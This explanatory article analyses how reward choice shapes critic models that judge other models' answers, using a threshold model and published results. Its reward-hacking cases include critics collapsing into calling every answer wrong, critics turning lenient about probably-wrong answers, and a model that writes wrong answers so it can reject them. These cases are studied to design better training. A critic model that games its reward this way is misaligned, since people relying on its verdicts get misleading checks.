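# What critic models learn when rewarded for correct verdicts or for successful corrections

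## The critic, the actor and the two kinds of reward

In research on language models, a critic is a model that reads a question and another model's answer, gives a verdict on whether the answer is right, and writes feedback. The model that produced the answer, called the actor, reads the feedback and revises its answer. Researchers build critics partly because a second attempt with good advice often succeeds where the first failed, and partly because people need help supervising models on work that is too long or too hard to check unaided. Training a critic requires a reward, a number that scores each critique. The reward can depend on whether the verdict was correct or on whether the actor's revision was correct, and these two rewards produce different critics.

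### One round of critique and revision

For example, an actor asked "What is 17 × 6 − 4?" might work out 17 × 6 as 92, subtract 4 and answer 88. The critic reads the question and the working. Its verdict is "wrong", and its feedback is that 17 × 6 splits into 60 and 42, so the actor should redo the multiplication. The actor then gets 102 and changes its answer to 98.

During training, an oracle checks both answers. For arithmetic, the oracle compares each answer with a reference answer, so 88 scores 0 and 98 scores 1. For code, it is usually a set of unit tests, which run the program on known inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. The loop can also make a correct answer wrong. If the actor had first answered 98 and the critic had objected to the multiplication, the actor might have changed its answer to 88.

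Most of the formal set-up comes from two papers. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained critics for mathematics, using models of 3 and 7 billion parameters from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a critic for competitive programming, using the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. In both, the critic and the actor start from the same base model, and only the critic changes during reinforcement learning. In *Critique-RL*'s notation, $x$ is the question, $y$ the first answer, $c$ the critique and $y'$ the revision, and $r_{\text{oracle}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

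The oracle is normally unavailable after training, since anyone who had the reference answer would not need the critic, so the critic's verdict is needed in practice. The programming critic of Xie and colleagues writes an analysis, then suggestions, then an overall judgement of "correct" or "incorrect", and in use, revision stops when the judgement is "correct". A wrong verdict can therefore end the process too early or send a correct answer back for unnecessary repairs.

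### From critiques to training

Both groups first fine-tune the critic on example critiques to teach it the format, then switch to reinforcement learning, which doesn't require anyone to write an ideal critique. The critic writes many critiques, each one receives a reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring critiques more probable and low-scoring ones less so.

The raw reward is a poor guide by itself. Almost any critique of the 88 above would lead to a right revision, because the actor only needs a second look, while an excellent critique of a failed olympiad proof might still lead nowhere. The remedy is to have the critic write several critiques of the *same* answer and to compare them with one another. The group's average then serves as a baseline. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, critique $i$ with reward $R_i$ gets the advantage

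$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A positive advantage makes the critique more probable, a negative one less.

Suppose the critic writes eight critiques of one wrong answer, the group size in the programming experiments, and two lead to a correct revision. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each of the two successful critiques gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each of the other six gets about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from that answer.

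Xi and colleagues chose RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which *Back to Basics* (2024) describes. It subtracts the average reward of the other critiques in the group from each critique's reward, and does not divide by the standard deviation. In the example, the advantages are +0.86 and −0.29. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) shows that subtracting the average of the others equals subtracting the whole group's mean, up to a constant factor. So under both methods, adding the same number to every reward in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves them unchanged under GRPO, because $\sigma$ scales by the same factor, but under RLOO it changes the size of the update.

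Before using group comparison, Xie and colleagues tried PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which trains a second network to predict the reward, but found the predictions unstable. They think this is because the quality of a critique depends on the whole text, so it is hard for the network to link the reward to a particular part. Group comparison requires many samples. They drew four first solutions per problem and eight critiques of each, which makes 32 critiques, 32 revisions and 32 runs of the unit tests each time a problem is used.

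The other standard ingredient is the KL term, a penalty that holds the critic near its starting point. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities over texts have moved from those of a reference model, here the critic as it stood after fine-tuning. Xi and colleagues maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_c - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi^{\text{SFT}} \,\|\, \pi^{\text{RL}}\right)\right],$$

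where $r_c$ is whichever reward they are testing, $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the fine-tuned critic, $\pi^{\text{RL}}$ is the critic in training, and $\beta$ is 0.01. GRPO has the same kind of term, but as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the penalty goes directly into the loss and leaves the reward alone.

The KL term discourages a critic from producing strange text that happens to earn reward, but it does much less to stop the critic from changing how often it gives each verdict. If a critic begins training by calling half of all answers wrong and ends by calling 99 in 100 wrong, the penalty for that shift in a single word is about 0.016 under the formula above, against a possible reward of 1.

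### Four rewards and four outcomes

The verdict reward, which Xi and colleagues write as $r_{\text{dis}}$ (for "discrimination"), is 1 if the verdict matches the oracle and 0 otherwise:

$$r_{\text{dis}} = \mathbb{1}\left[f(x,y,c) = r_{\text{oracle}}(x,y)\right].$$

Here $f$ extracts the verdict from the critique. The critic in the 88 example earns 1, and would earn 1 even if its feedback made no sense. This reward takes little compute because the actor doesn't need to revise.

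Correction rewards depend on the revision. The same paper defines three of them. The simplest is whether the revision is right:

$$r_{\text{refine}} = r_{\text{oracle}}(x,y').$$

The second subtracts the correctness of the first answer, so that it measures change:

$$r_{\Delta} = r_{\text{oracle}}(x,y') - r_{\text{oracle}}(x,y).$$

The third puts most of its weight on mending wrong answers:

$$r_{\text{correction}} = \begin{cases} 1.0 & \text{if the first answer is wrong and the revision right,}\\ 0.2 & \text{if both are right,}\\ 0 & \text{if the revision is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

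None of the three contains the verdict. It affects them only through the actor, who reads it along with the rest of the critique.

A first answer and its revision can each be right or wrong, which gives four possible transitions.

| Transition | First answer | Revision | $r_{\text{refine}}$ | $r_{\Delta}$ | $r_{\text{correction}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | wrong | right | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
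| Kept right | right | right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Spoiled | right | wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Still wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

$r_{\Delta}$ and $r_{\text{refine}}$ differ only by a number that is fixed before the critic starts writing, because the critic has no influence over the first answer. Only $r_{\Delta}$ goes negative when the actor spoils a right answer, but this doesn't make it stricter than $r_{\text{refine}}$. When the first answer is right, the critic can only make "kept right" or "spoiled" more likely, and the gap between those outcomes is 1 under both rewards. A baseline over critiques of the same answer removes the difference between the two rewards. Even without one, they push the critic in the same direction on average, and only the noise differs. The third reward has a gap of 1 when the first answer is wrong and 0.2 when it is right, so it trains the critic differently.

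The table also yields the two rates that describe a critic's effect on an actor. The repair rate is the share of wrong first answers that the actor repairs, and the flip rate is the share of right first answers that it spoils:

$$\text{repair rate} = \frac{\text{repaired}}{\text{repaired} + \text{still wrong}}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{spoiled}}{\text{spoiled} + \text{kept right}}.$$

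If the actor's initial answers are right with frequency $p$, its accuracy after one round is $p\,(1 - \text{flip rate}) + (1-p)\,(\text{repair rate})$. A flip here means a change from a right answer to a wrong one, so a given flip rate lowers accuracy most when $p$ is high.

Papers do not always use the same denominator for repaired and spoiled solutions, so their figures need care. Xie and colleagues describe two of their columns as fractions of the initially wrong and initially right solutions, but the numbers only add up as shares of *all* solutions. On CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, Qwen2.5-Coder started at 7.88% right. With the trained critic it repaired 4.73%, spoiled 0.85% and ended at 11.76%, which is exactly 7.88 + 4.73 − 0.85. Dividing repairs by the initially wrong solutions gives a repair rate of about 5%, and dividing spoiled solutions by the initially right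 ones gives a flip rate of about 11%. On MBPP+, a set of much easier problems where the actor started at 77.83%, the shares were 2.43% and 1.43%, so the repair rate was about 11% and the flip rate under 2%. The critic therefore did more harm to right answers on the hard problems, although comparing 0.85% with 1.43% would suggest the opposite.

Three papers from 2026 combine these elements differently. *ReCrit* bases its reward classes on the transitions, using scientific questions, but it trains the model that responds to the feedback. *ProCrit* trains a critic for sarcasm detection in image-text pairs. It rewards the critic both for improving a frozen model's revision and for giving a score that agrees with the correctness of the answer. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* covers tasks with no reference answer. It rewards feedback only if the feedback names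 a real weakness, the actor follows it, and the response improves on that point. The last two conditions address a problem with all three correction rewards above: a correct revision does not prove that the critique caused it, since the actor might have corrected the 88 after any prompt to look again.

### History

The separation of judging from helping goes back at least to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). The OpenAI team treated "does this answer contain flaws?", "write a critique" and "is this critique valid and helpful?" as distinct tasks, and trained models on them by supervised learning, without reinforcement learning. Most of the work used summaries judged by human labellers, but code did the judging on some tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers, where a valid critique had to name a wrong digit and give its correct value.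 The team compared models' ability to recognise a bad answer with their ability to explain what was wrong with it, and found no clear trend of the second catching up with the first as models grew. They took this to mean that even large models have knowledge of flaws that they do not put into words.

A year later, *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) rewarded feedback by its effect on a second model. It used PPO to train a 770-million-parameter critic while GPT-3, more than 200 times larger, stayed fixed. The reward was how close GPT-3's revised output came to a reference text, a graded version of $r_{\text{refine}}$. On a test of sorting words alphabetically, GPT-3 initially got 63.7% of lists exactly right. Feedback from a critic with only supervised training lowered that to 38.9%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 66.1%. This was only 0.2 points above the 65.9% that GPT-3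 reached with the fixed instruction "Improve the answer" and no critic. Akyürek and colleagues also looked for feedback that had drifted away from natural language and found little. They gave the critic no separate reward for deciding whether an answer needed work, so it had to learn that implicitly.

*Retroformer* (Yao, Heinecke and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to agents that search for answers, shop on a simulated website or carry out household tasks in a text world, and that can retry after a failure. The reward is the score of the next attempt minus the score of the previous one, a graded version of $r_{\Delta}$. The feedback model receives the failed attempt's score before it writes anything, so it only has to work out why the attempt failed, whereas a critic without an oracle must also work out whether it failed.

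## Working out what each reward pays for before training

A critic without an oracle is rarely certain that an answer is wrong, so it needs a threshold for how much doubt warrants an objection. The reward sets this threshold, and a short calculation predicts it before training. The decision model used here is new and doesn't come from the papers on critic training, but it requires only the rewards from those papers and two rates that a small trial can estimate.

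### The decision model

Suppose that, given everything the critic can see, an answer is wrong with probability $q$. The actor keeps the answer if the critic endorses it and revises it if the critic objects. Revision turns a wrong answer right with probability $h$ and a right answer wrong with probability $b$. These are like the repair and flip rates, but they count only answers the critic objected to. The objection threshold is the value of $q$ above which objecting earns more than endorsing.

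Under the verdict reward $r_{\text{dis}}$, objecting earns $q$ on average and endorsing earns $1-q$, so the threshold for objecting is $q = 1/2$. The values of $h$ and $b$ don't affect this threshold because the reward doesn't depend on the revision.

A correction reward gives a number to each of the four transitions, but only two differences affect the choice. Let $H$ be the reward for "repaired" minus the reward for "still wrong", and let $B$ be the reward for "kept right" minus the reward for "spoiled". If the answer is wrong, objecting has a chance $h$ of gaining $H$. If the answer is right, objecting has a chance $b$ of losing $B$. On average, then, objecting beats endorsing by

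$$q\,h\,H - (1-q)\,b\,B.$$

Setting this to zero gives the threshold:

$$q^* = \frac{bB}{bB + hH}.$$

This is a standard formula applied in a new setting. For a classifier whose two kinds of error carry different losses, *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the threshold $C_{FP}/(C_{FP}+C_{FN})$, where $C_{FP}$ is the loss from a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ the loss from a miss. For a critic, a false alarm loses $bB$ on average and a missed error loses $hH$.

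### Why one critic is lenient and another finds fault

If, after an objection, an actor corrects 20% of its wrong answers and makes 30% of its right answers wrong, then $h = 0.2$ and $b = 0.3$.

| Reward | $H$ | $B$ | Objection threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r_{\text{dis}}$ | – | – | 0.50 |
| $r_{\text{refine}}$ | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| $r_{\Delta}$ | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| $r_{\text{correction}}$ | 1 | 0.2 | 0.23 |

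The best critic under $r_{\text{refine}}$ is lenient because, after an objection, this actor is more likely to spoil a right answer than to fix a wrong one. If an answer has a 55% chance of being wrong, an objection has a 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11 chance of fixing it and a 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.135 chance of spoiling it, so the critic has a higher expected reward if it endorses the answer, even though the answer is probably wrong.

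Under $r_{\text{correction}}$, a repair adds 1 to the reward and a spoiled answer subtracts 0.2, so one repair offsets five spoiled answers. With $q = 0.3$, an objection has a 0.06 chance of leading to a repair and a 0.21 chance of spoiling the answer. The latter lowers the expected reward by 0.042, so the critic gains 0.018 on average by objecting to an answer that is probably right, even though the objection lowers the actor's expected accuracy by 0.15. Critics moved in these two directions in the training runs of Xi and colleagues.

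The ratio $B/H$ is the number of repairs needed to offset one spoiled answer. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) defines the same ratio for models that revise their own answers without a critic, but tests only a value of 1, which is also the value under $r_{\text{refine}}$. *ReCrit* assigns 1.0 to a repair, 0.6 to an answer kept right, −1.0 to a spoiled one and −0.1 to one still wrong. These weights make the ratio about 1.45, which would put a separate critic's threshold at 0.69 with this actor.

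Lenience under $r_{\text{refine}}$ is appropriate if only the final answer matters. With $h$ and $b$ fixed and a single revision, a threshold of 0.60 maximizes final accuracy, which is what $r_{\text{refine}}$ measures. But lenience is a problem for anyone who uses the verdict for something else, such as deciding which answers a person should check. Every answer with $q$ between 0.50 and 0.60 gets the verdict "correct" even though it is more likely wrong.

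### Why $r_{\Delta}$ and $r_{\text{refine}}$ give the same training signal

The two rewards have the same $H$ and $B$, so they have the same threshold. They differ only by the correctness of the original answer, $k = r_{\text{oracle}}(x,y)$. When the training algorithm compares critiques of a single answer, subtracting the group's mean removes $k$, so both rewards produce the same updates. Suppose the critic writes eight critiques of a right answer, and the actor changes it to a wrong one after two of them. The rewards are six 1s and two 0s under $r_{\text{refine}}$, and six 0s and two −1s under $r_{\Delta}$. In both cases the advantages are about +0.58 and −1.73.

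Xie and colleagues meet the condition because they compute each advantage among critiques of the same problem and solution. *ReCrit* does not, because it samples several first answers to each question and normalises across them, so $k$ varies within a group. A right answer that stays right and a wrong answer that stays wrong would earn 1 and 0 under $r_{\text{refine}}$, but both would earn 0 under $r_{\Delta}$. For a separate critic trained with RLOO, the variation in $k$ would add only noise, because the critic has no control over $k$. It would matter more if training also updated the model that writes the first answer, since $r_{\Delta}$ gives more for a wrong answer that is later corrected than for a right answer that is kept.

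Xi and colleagues tried replacing $r_{\text{refine}}$ with $r_{\Delta}$ when training Qwen2.5-3B, in the stage that combines a correction reward with the verdict reward. Accuracy after revision fell from 48.6% to 48.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 56.7% to 53.9% on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. They suggest that $r_{\text{refine}}$ does better because it matches the test measure more closely. Even in this stage, though, the two rewards differ only by a constant for each answer, so that cannot explain the drop. The larger drop amounts to seven of AQuA's 254 test questions, and chance variation between training runs seems a more likely cause.

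### How the actor moves the threshold

Under $r_{\text{refine}}$, the threshold is $b/(b+h)$, which is above 1/2 only when $b$ is larger than $h$, so the best critic is lenient for some actors and fault-finding for others. Under $r_{\text{correction}}$, the best critic is fault-finding unless $b$ is more than five times $h$.

The fraction $b/(b+h)$ has a second meaning. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) models repeated revision of one question with fixed chances of keeping a right answer and of repairing a wrong one. In the notation used here, if $p_t$ is the chance that the answer is right after round $t$,

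$$p_{t+1} = (1-b)\,p_t + h\,(1-p_t).$$

If the critic objected every time, this chance would settle at $h/(b+h)$, whatever its starting value. For the example actor, that is 40%. Each objection moves the chance towards 40%, so it helps only when the chance is below 40%, meaning $q$ is above 0.60. Xie and colleagues simulated a similar process with what they call weak critiquing ($h = 0.15$, $b = 0.3$) and strong critiquing ($h = 0.3$, $b = 0.1$). Under $r_{\text{refine}}$, the thresholds for $q$ in these two cases are 0.67 and 0.25.

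The closest published precedent is the break-even rule of Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*. Their critic, a model of 0.6 billion parameters, watches an agent at work and predicts whether it will fail. If failure looks likely, the system undoes the agent's last action or adds a warning. Intervention raises the success rate when

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d},$$

where $p$ is the agent's failure rate without the critic, $r$ the share of failures that become successes and $d$ the share of successes that become failures. This is the $r_{\text{refine}}$ threshold applied to a whole set of tasks instead of a single answer. The rule passed a modest test on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. A 50-task pilot with Qwen-3-8B gave a break-even point of about 82% against a failure rate of about 89%, so the rule predicted a gain, and in the full run the best-supported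 result was a rise in success from 5.8% to 8.6%. The pilot had only about five successes per run from which to estimate $d$.

Measured rates differ enough between actors to change which habit is rewarded. In the table below, the rows for GLM-4.7, Qwen-3-8B and MiniMax-M2.1 use Vasudev and colleagues' rates on question answering and general assistant tasks. The last two rows use Zhang's rates for models revising their own answers on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

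| Actor | $h$ | $b$ | Threshold, $r_{\text{refine}}$ or $r_{\Delta}$ | Threshold, $r_{\text{correction}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

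These rates are stand-ins, since none of them comes from written critiques of finished answers. Those for MiniMax-M2.1 are especially rough. Its 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions would nearly cancel, yet the same paper reports that the model's success on one benchmark fell from 64% to 38%. Still, the rates differ widely between models. Trained on $r_{\text{refine}}$, the best critic for GLM-4.7 would object to an answer with a 45% chance of being wrong, while the best critic for MiniMax-M2.1 would endorse an answer with a 70% chance of being wrong.

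A more obedient actor, one that changes its answer more readily after an objection, raises both $h$ and $b$, so the effect takes some working out. Suppose that a question has one right answer. After an objection, the actor abandons a wrong answer with probability $a_w$ and a right answer with probability $a_r$, and what replaces a wrong answer is right with probability $g$. Then $h = a_w g$. But $b = a_r$, because anything that replaces the right answer is wrong. The threshold under $r_{\text{refine}}$ becomes

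$$\frac{a_r}{a_r + a_w g}.$$

An actor that checks objections before accepting them might have $a_w = 0.6$ and $a_r = 0.1$. With $g = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.25. An actor that abandons its answer after every objection has $a_w = a_r = 1$, which raises the threshold to 0.67. Making the actor obedient therefore changes the best critic from fault-finding to lenient. A more skilful actor has a higher $g$, which lowers the threshold, but if the actor is completely obedient, the threshold can't fall below 1/2. This is relevant to the experiments of Xi and colleagues, who trained their actor to follow critiques faithfully.

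Under $r_{\text{refine}}$, the verdict that earns the most reward is least reliable when the actor can't use the critic's help. Suppose the actor has a 2% chance of mending a proof if it is wrong and a 30% chance of spoiling it if it is correct. The threshold for objecting is then 0.94, so the critic earns more by endorsing the proof even when it is 90% likely to be wrong. If $h$ is zero and the answer is certainly wrong, objecting and endorsing earn the same reward, so the reward favors neither verdict. Under $r_{\text{dis}}$, the threshold stays at 1/2 in these cases.

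### Where the prediction can fail

In this model, the actor always keeps an answer that the critic endorses, but in practice the actor might still revise such an answer. If it corrects endorsed wrong answers at a rate $h_0$ and makes endorsed right ones wrong at a rate $b_0$, the formula still holds with $h - h_0$ and $b - b_0$ in place of $h$ and $b$, provided both differences are positive.

Treating $h$ and $b$ as fixed is a more serious simplification, because they depend on what the critic writes. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions to reconsider the same answers to yes-or-no reading questions. More forceful instructions to switch increased the number of correct answers spoiled more than the number of wrong answers repaired. Vasudev and colleagues replaced a stock warning with a short explanation, written by the agent's own model, of what might be going wrong. Qwen-3-8B's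 success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its 57.0% with no critic, while MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. More detailed feedback can evidently raise $b$ as well as $h$.

A critic trained on correction rewards can therefore increase its reward by changing when it objects or how it words its objections. Changing the wording moves the threshold during training. If better feedback raised $h$ from 0.2 to 0.4 in the worked example, the $r_{\text{refine}}$ threshold would fall from 0.60 to 0.43, and a critic that had become lenient early in training would then get more reward by objecting more often. A single measurement of $h$ and $b$ before training predicts how the reward will first change the critic's behavior better than it predicts the critic's behavior after training.

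The meaning of $q$ also needs explaining, because critics don't normally state a probability. *To do or not to do* (2021), which deals with cost-sensitive decisions, notes that such a threshold needs calibrated probabilities, not just a score that ranks cases. A score can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. For GLM-4.7, the critic of Vasudev and colleagues would score a failing example above a successful one about 97 times in 100, yet its confidence and its accuracy differed by 0.355 on average before correction. In the decision model, $q$ is best read as the actual share of wrong answers among those that look alike to the critic. Reinforcement learning can respond to that share without the critic computing it, but a designer can't take $q$ from the critic's stated confidence.

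Finally, training may stop well short of the best policy. The incentive to give the right verdict is much weaker under correction rewards. When $q = 0.8$, objecting yields 0.60 more reward than endorsing under $r_{\text{dis}}$, but only 0.10 more under $r_{\text{refine}}$ in the worked example. Near the threshold, even a small KL penalty can keep the critic close to its initial policy. At $q = 0.3$ under $r_{\text{correction}}$, moving from 50% objections to 99% adds about 0.009 in reward, less than the 0.016 KL penalty for the shift. Training can also stall if the critic rarely objects at the start. If it objects only 2% of the time, about 85% of groups of eight critiques contain no objection, so the algorithm has nothing to compare with the endorsements.

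Even the verdict reward takes time to work. When Xi and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-3B critic on $r_{\text{dis}}$ alone, its verdict accuracy on MATH rose from 66.5% to 78.7% in 500 steps. Further training, partly with a mixed reward, raised it to 86.5%, so the critic still had more to learn about judging answers after the first 500 steps.

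## Training on verdicts: leniency, reflexive fault-finding and empty explanations

Under the verdict reward, a critic earns the most by objecting whenever $q$, the chance that an answer is wrong given what the critic can see, is above 1/2. This threshold is the same for every actor, but $q$ depends on how many of the training answers are wrong. If most of them are wrong, a critic can earn a high reward by objecting to every answer without reading it. The reward also gives a critic nothing extra for explaining its verdict well.

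### The base rate

If 75% of the training answers are wrong, a critic that always says "wrong" gets an average reward of 0.75. A critic that reads every answer and correctly judges 70% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones gets only 0.70, so it would do better by always saying "wrong". Even the answers it judges to be right are wrong 56% of the time, because wrong answers are so common. Reading the answers earns more reward only when the critic's accuracy exceeds 75%.

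Always objecting is the best policy for such a critic as long as the share of wrong answers stays the same. On an easier set of questions, where 25% of the answers are wrong, an answer that looks right to the same critic is wrong only 12.5% of the time, but a critic that learned in training to always object would still reject it.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, derive the direction of the push. Let $p$ be the share of training answers that are right, $e$ the share of right answers that the critic endorses, and $o$ the share of wrong answers that it objects to. The average verdict reward is $pe + (1-p)o$. Over a short stretch of training, they treat $e + o$ as a constant $s$, so that whatever the critic gains on one kind of answer it loses on the other. The reward is then

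$$(1-p)\,s + (2p-1)\,e.$$

When fewer than half of the answers are right, $2p-1$ is negative, and the critic gets more reward by endorsing fewer right answers. When more than half are right, $2p-1$ is positive, and the critic gets more reward by endorsing more of them. In the paper's training of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, $p$ was about 0.1 early on and about 0.45 late, so the coefficient went from −0.8 to −0.1, and the push towards "wrong" weakened but never reversed.

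The sum $e + o$ can't stay constant all the way to a collapse. A critic that judges 80% of each kind correctly has a sum of 1.6, while one that always objects has a sum of 1. Going to that extreme therefore lowers the sum for a skilled critic but changes it very little for a weak one.

### A collapse into fault-finding

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) observed the extreme case in *Critique to Verify*. Their method, Mirror-Critique, trains Qwen2.5-Math models to critique mathematics answers produced during a solver's training. The critic first learns from example critiques, then by reinforcement learning on the verdict reward. When about 75% of the answers in the data were wrong, the critic quickly drifted towards calling every answer wrong. The problem went away when they sampled right and wrong answers in equal numbers.

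The evidence is a set of training curves from one experiment, but it fits the arithmetic well. The group had also removed the KL term, so nothing pulled the critic back towards its starting point. A KL term of the usual size would probably not have kept it there. On such data, a critic that goes from objecting 50% of the time to 99%, without reading what it judges, gains about 0.245 in reward, while the KL penalty worked out earlier is about 0.016.

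Group comparison also makes the collapsed state hard to leave, because the algorithm has nothing to compare when every verdict in a group is the same. Yang, Guo and colleagues sampled 16 critiques per answer. Even with that many, a critic that objects 99% of the time regardless of the answer would produce no endorsements in about 85% of groups.

Imbalance doesn't always have this effect. Yang, Wang and colleagues trained one model both to answer questions and to critique its own answers, and compared three ways of choosing which answers to critique. Half the answers in each test set were wrong, so a critic that always objected would have scored 50%.

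| Choice of answers for Qwen2.5-7B to critique | Average verdict accuracy, five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Random | 74.9% |
| Random, with a larger reward for verdicts on the rarer kind | 77.4% |
| One right and one wrong answer per question | 78.6% |

Performance was 3.7 points lower with random sampling than with the balanced choice, a real loss but far from a collapse. The difference from Mirror-Critique may come from the joint training, in which the share of right answers rose steadily towards one half.

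The third method also closes a smaller loophole. If a training set is balanced overall but not within each question, a critic can do better than chance by calling answers to hard questions wrong and answers to easy ones right. When each question has one right and one wrong answer, the critic can't predict the verdict from the question alone.

The second method pays $0.35/p$ for endorsing a right answer and $0.35/(1-p)$ for catching a wrong one. At $p = 0.25$, these are 1.40 and 0.47. In the decision model, the objection threshold becomes

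$$q^* = \frac{1/p}{1/p + 1/(1-p)} = 1 - p,$$

which is the base rate of wrong answers, here 0.75. The critic then gains by objecting only if its reading makes the answer look *more* suspect than an average one. In principle this yields the same decisions as balanced sampling.

In practice the weights can have no effect. When a group consists of critiques of a single answer, the weight scales every reward in it equally, and GRPO cancels that factor. Yang, Wang and colleagues describe mixing answers and critiques in the same group before computing advantages, which would preserve the weights' effect. Someone training a separate critic with GRPO would do better to balance the data instead, or to use a method such as RLOO that keeps the scale of the reward.

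Where the weights still affect training, they also let the designer choose the threshold. The same group tried a reward of 0.8 for catching a wrong answer and 0.6 for endorsing a right one, which puts the threshold at 0.43, then swapped the two rewards, which puts it at 0.57. The first critic endorsed fewer of the right answers, but a larger share of its endorsements were correct. The second critic showed the opposite pattern, and both shifts match the prediction.

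### Leniency, so far a prediction

By the same argument, a critic that trains mostly on right answers should drift towards endorsing everything. No published report seems to show a verdict reward causing this drift, so it remains a prediction. Reports may be lacking because researchers tend to pick difficult questions for reinforcement learning, which makes wrong answers plentiful. The drift may also go unnoticed, because many critics are lenient before training and a critic that stays lenient looks like one that failed to learn.

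The most useful counterexample is *Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, to solve mathematics problems and critique each of its own steps as it goes. The verdict reward depends only on the critique of the final answer. The table shows the model's averages over five benchmarks after fine-tuning, and after reinforcement learning without and with a verdict reward.

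| Training | Answers that were wrong | Answers flagged as wrong | Wrong answers caught | Right answers endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 28.6% | 3.6% | 11.4% | 98.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, no verdict reward | 40.4% | 10.7% | 21.2% | 95.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with verdict reward | 38.5% | 21.3% | 42.6% | 89.8% |

The first two columns of figures come from the paper's raw counts. Xu and colleagues put the share of wrong answers at 27%, 35% and 29%, but those numbers match the share of mistaken *verdicts* in their counts. The correction matters because they cite the closeness of 21% and 29% as a sign that the critic had not collapsed. It had not, but it flagged only a little more than half as many answers as it should have and missed most of the wrong ones.

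The average also doesn't reflect the critic's poor result on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions. About 69% of the answers were wrong, and the critic flagged 18%. Its verdicts were right 43% of the time, whereas calling every answer wrong would have been right about 69% of the time.

Most of the answers on these benchmarks were right, so if the training problems were similar, the base rate favoured endorsing answers. Even so, the verdict reward made the critic much less lenient. A majority of right answers is therefore not enough to cause a collapse into leniency, at least in this single-seed run. It is impossible to tell from these results whether the remaining leniency came from the high share of right answers or from the critic's leniency before training.

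It may have helped that each group held eight different solutions to one problem, each with its own critique. Even if the model endorsed all eight, endorsing the right solutions earned 1 and endorsing the wrong ones earned 0, so the training algorithm still had different rewards to compare. Eight endorsements of the same solution would all have earned the same reward and produced no update.

### When the critic also writes the answers

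A model that both writes and judges the answers can change the base rate of correct answers. Yang, Wang and colleagues found this when they rewarded Qwen2.5-7B only for its verdicts on fresh answers that it kept producing itself. The model seemed to find a shortcut, which was to write wrong answers, an easy task, and then call them all wrong. Using a fixed set of answers worked much better. Fresh answers worked better only when the training also rewarded the model for getting them right.

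In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a similar risk for a model that solves problems and also compares pairs of its own solutions. The model might write empty solutions that it can safely reject, so they require each training pair to contain a correct solution. They do not claim to have observed this behavior.

A separate critic with a fixed actor cannot control the first answers, so its designer can set the base rate once and expect it to stay the same. If the actor is also learning, the base rate changes during training and the designer needs to check it regularly.

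### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Balanced data removes the incentive to always give the same verdict, but it doesn't improve the text before the verdict, because the reward depends only on that one word. Guessing is still right half the time. If a critic understands 60% of the answers and guesses on the rest, its verdicts are right 80% of the time, and a quarter of those right verdicts are lucky guesses. Yang, Wang and colleagues make the same point by contrasting this with ordinary problem-solving, where a model with faulty reasoning rarely reaches the right number.

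Rewarding correct verdicts still indirectly encourages good reasoning somewhat. Over many critiques, sound reading produces correct verdicts more often than guessing does, so training favours it on average. Xu and colleagues found evidence of this when they based the critique reward only on the verdict on the final answer, and their model also got better at judging intermediate steps. It caught 57.3% of the steps that GPT-5-mini judged faulty, compared with 31.6% without that reward. These figures cover only the critic's mark for each step, and its explanations could still be poor.

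This indirect help fades once the verdicts are reliable. If all eight critiques of an answer reach the right verdict, they all get an advantage of zero, whether their explanations are good or bad. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports a run in which this happened in 137 of 150 training steps, leaving no learning signal. The model's output combined a decision with reasons, and its score on an exact check of the reasoning drifted from 0.731 to about 0.714. When the same starting model was trained on the exact check instead, it reached a mean of 0.871 over two runs. The paper attributes the difference to a check of the decision alone saturating long before the reasons are right.

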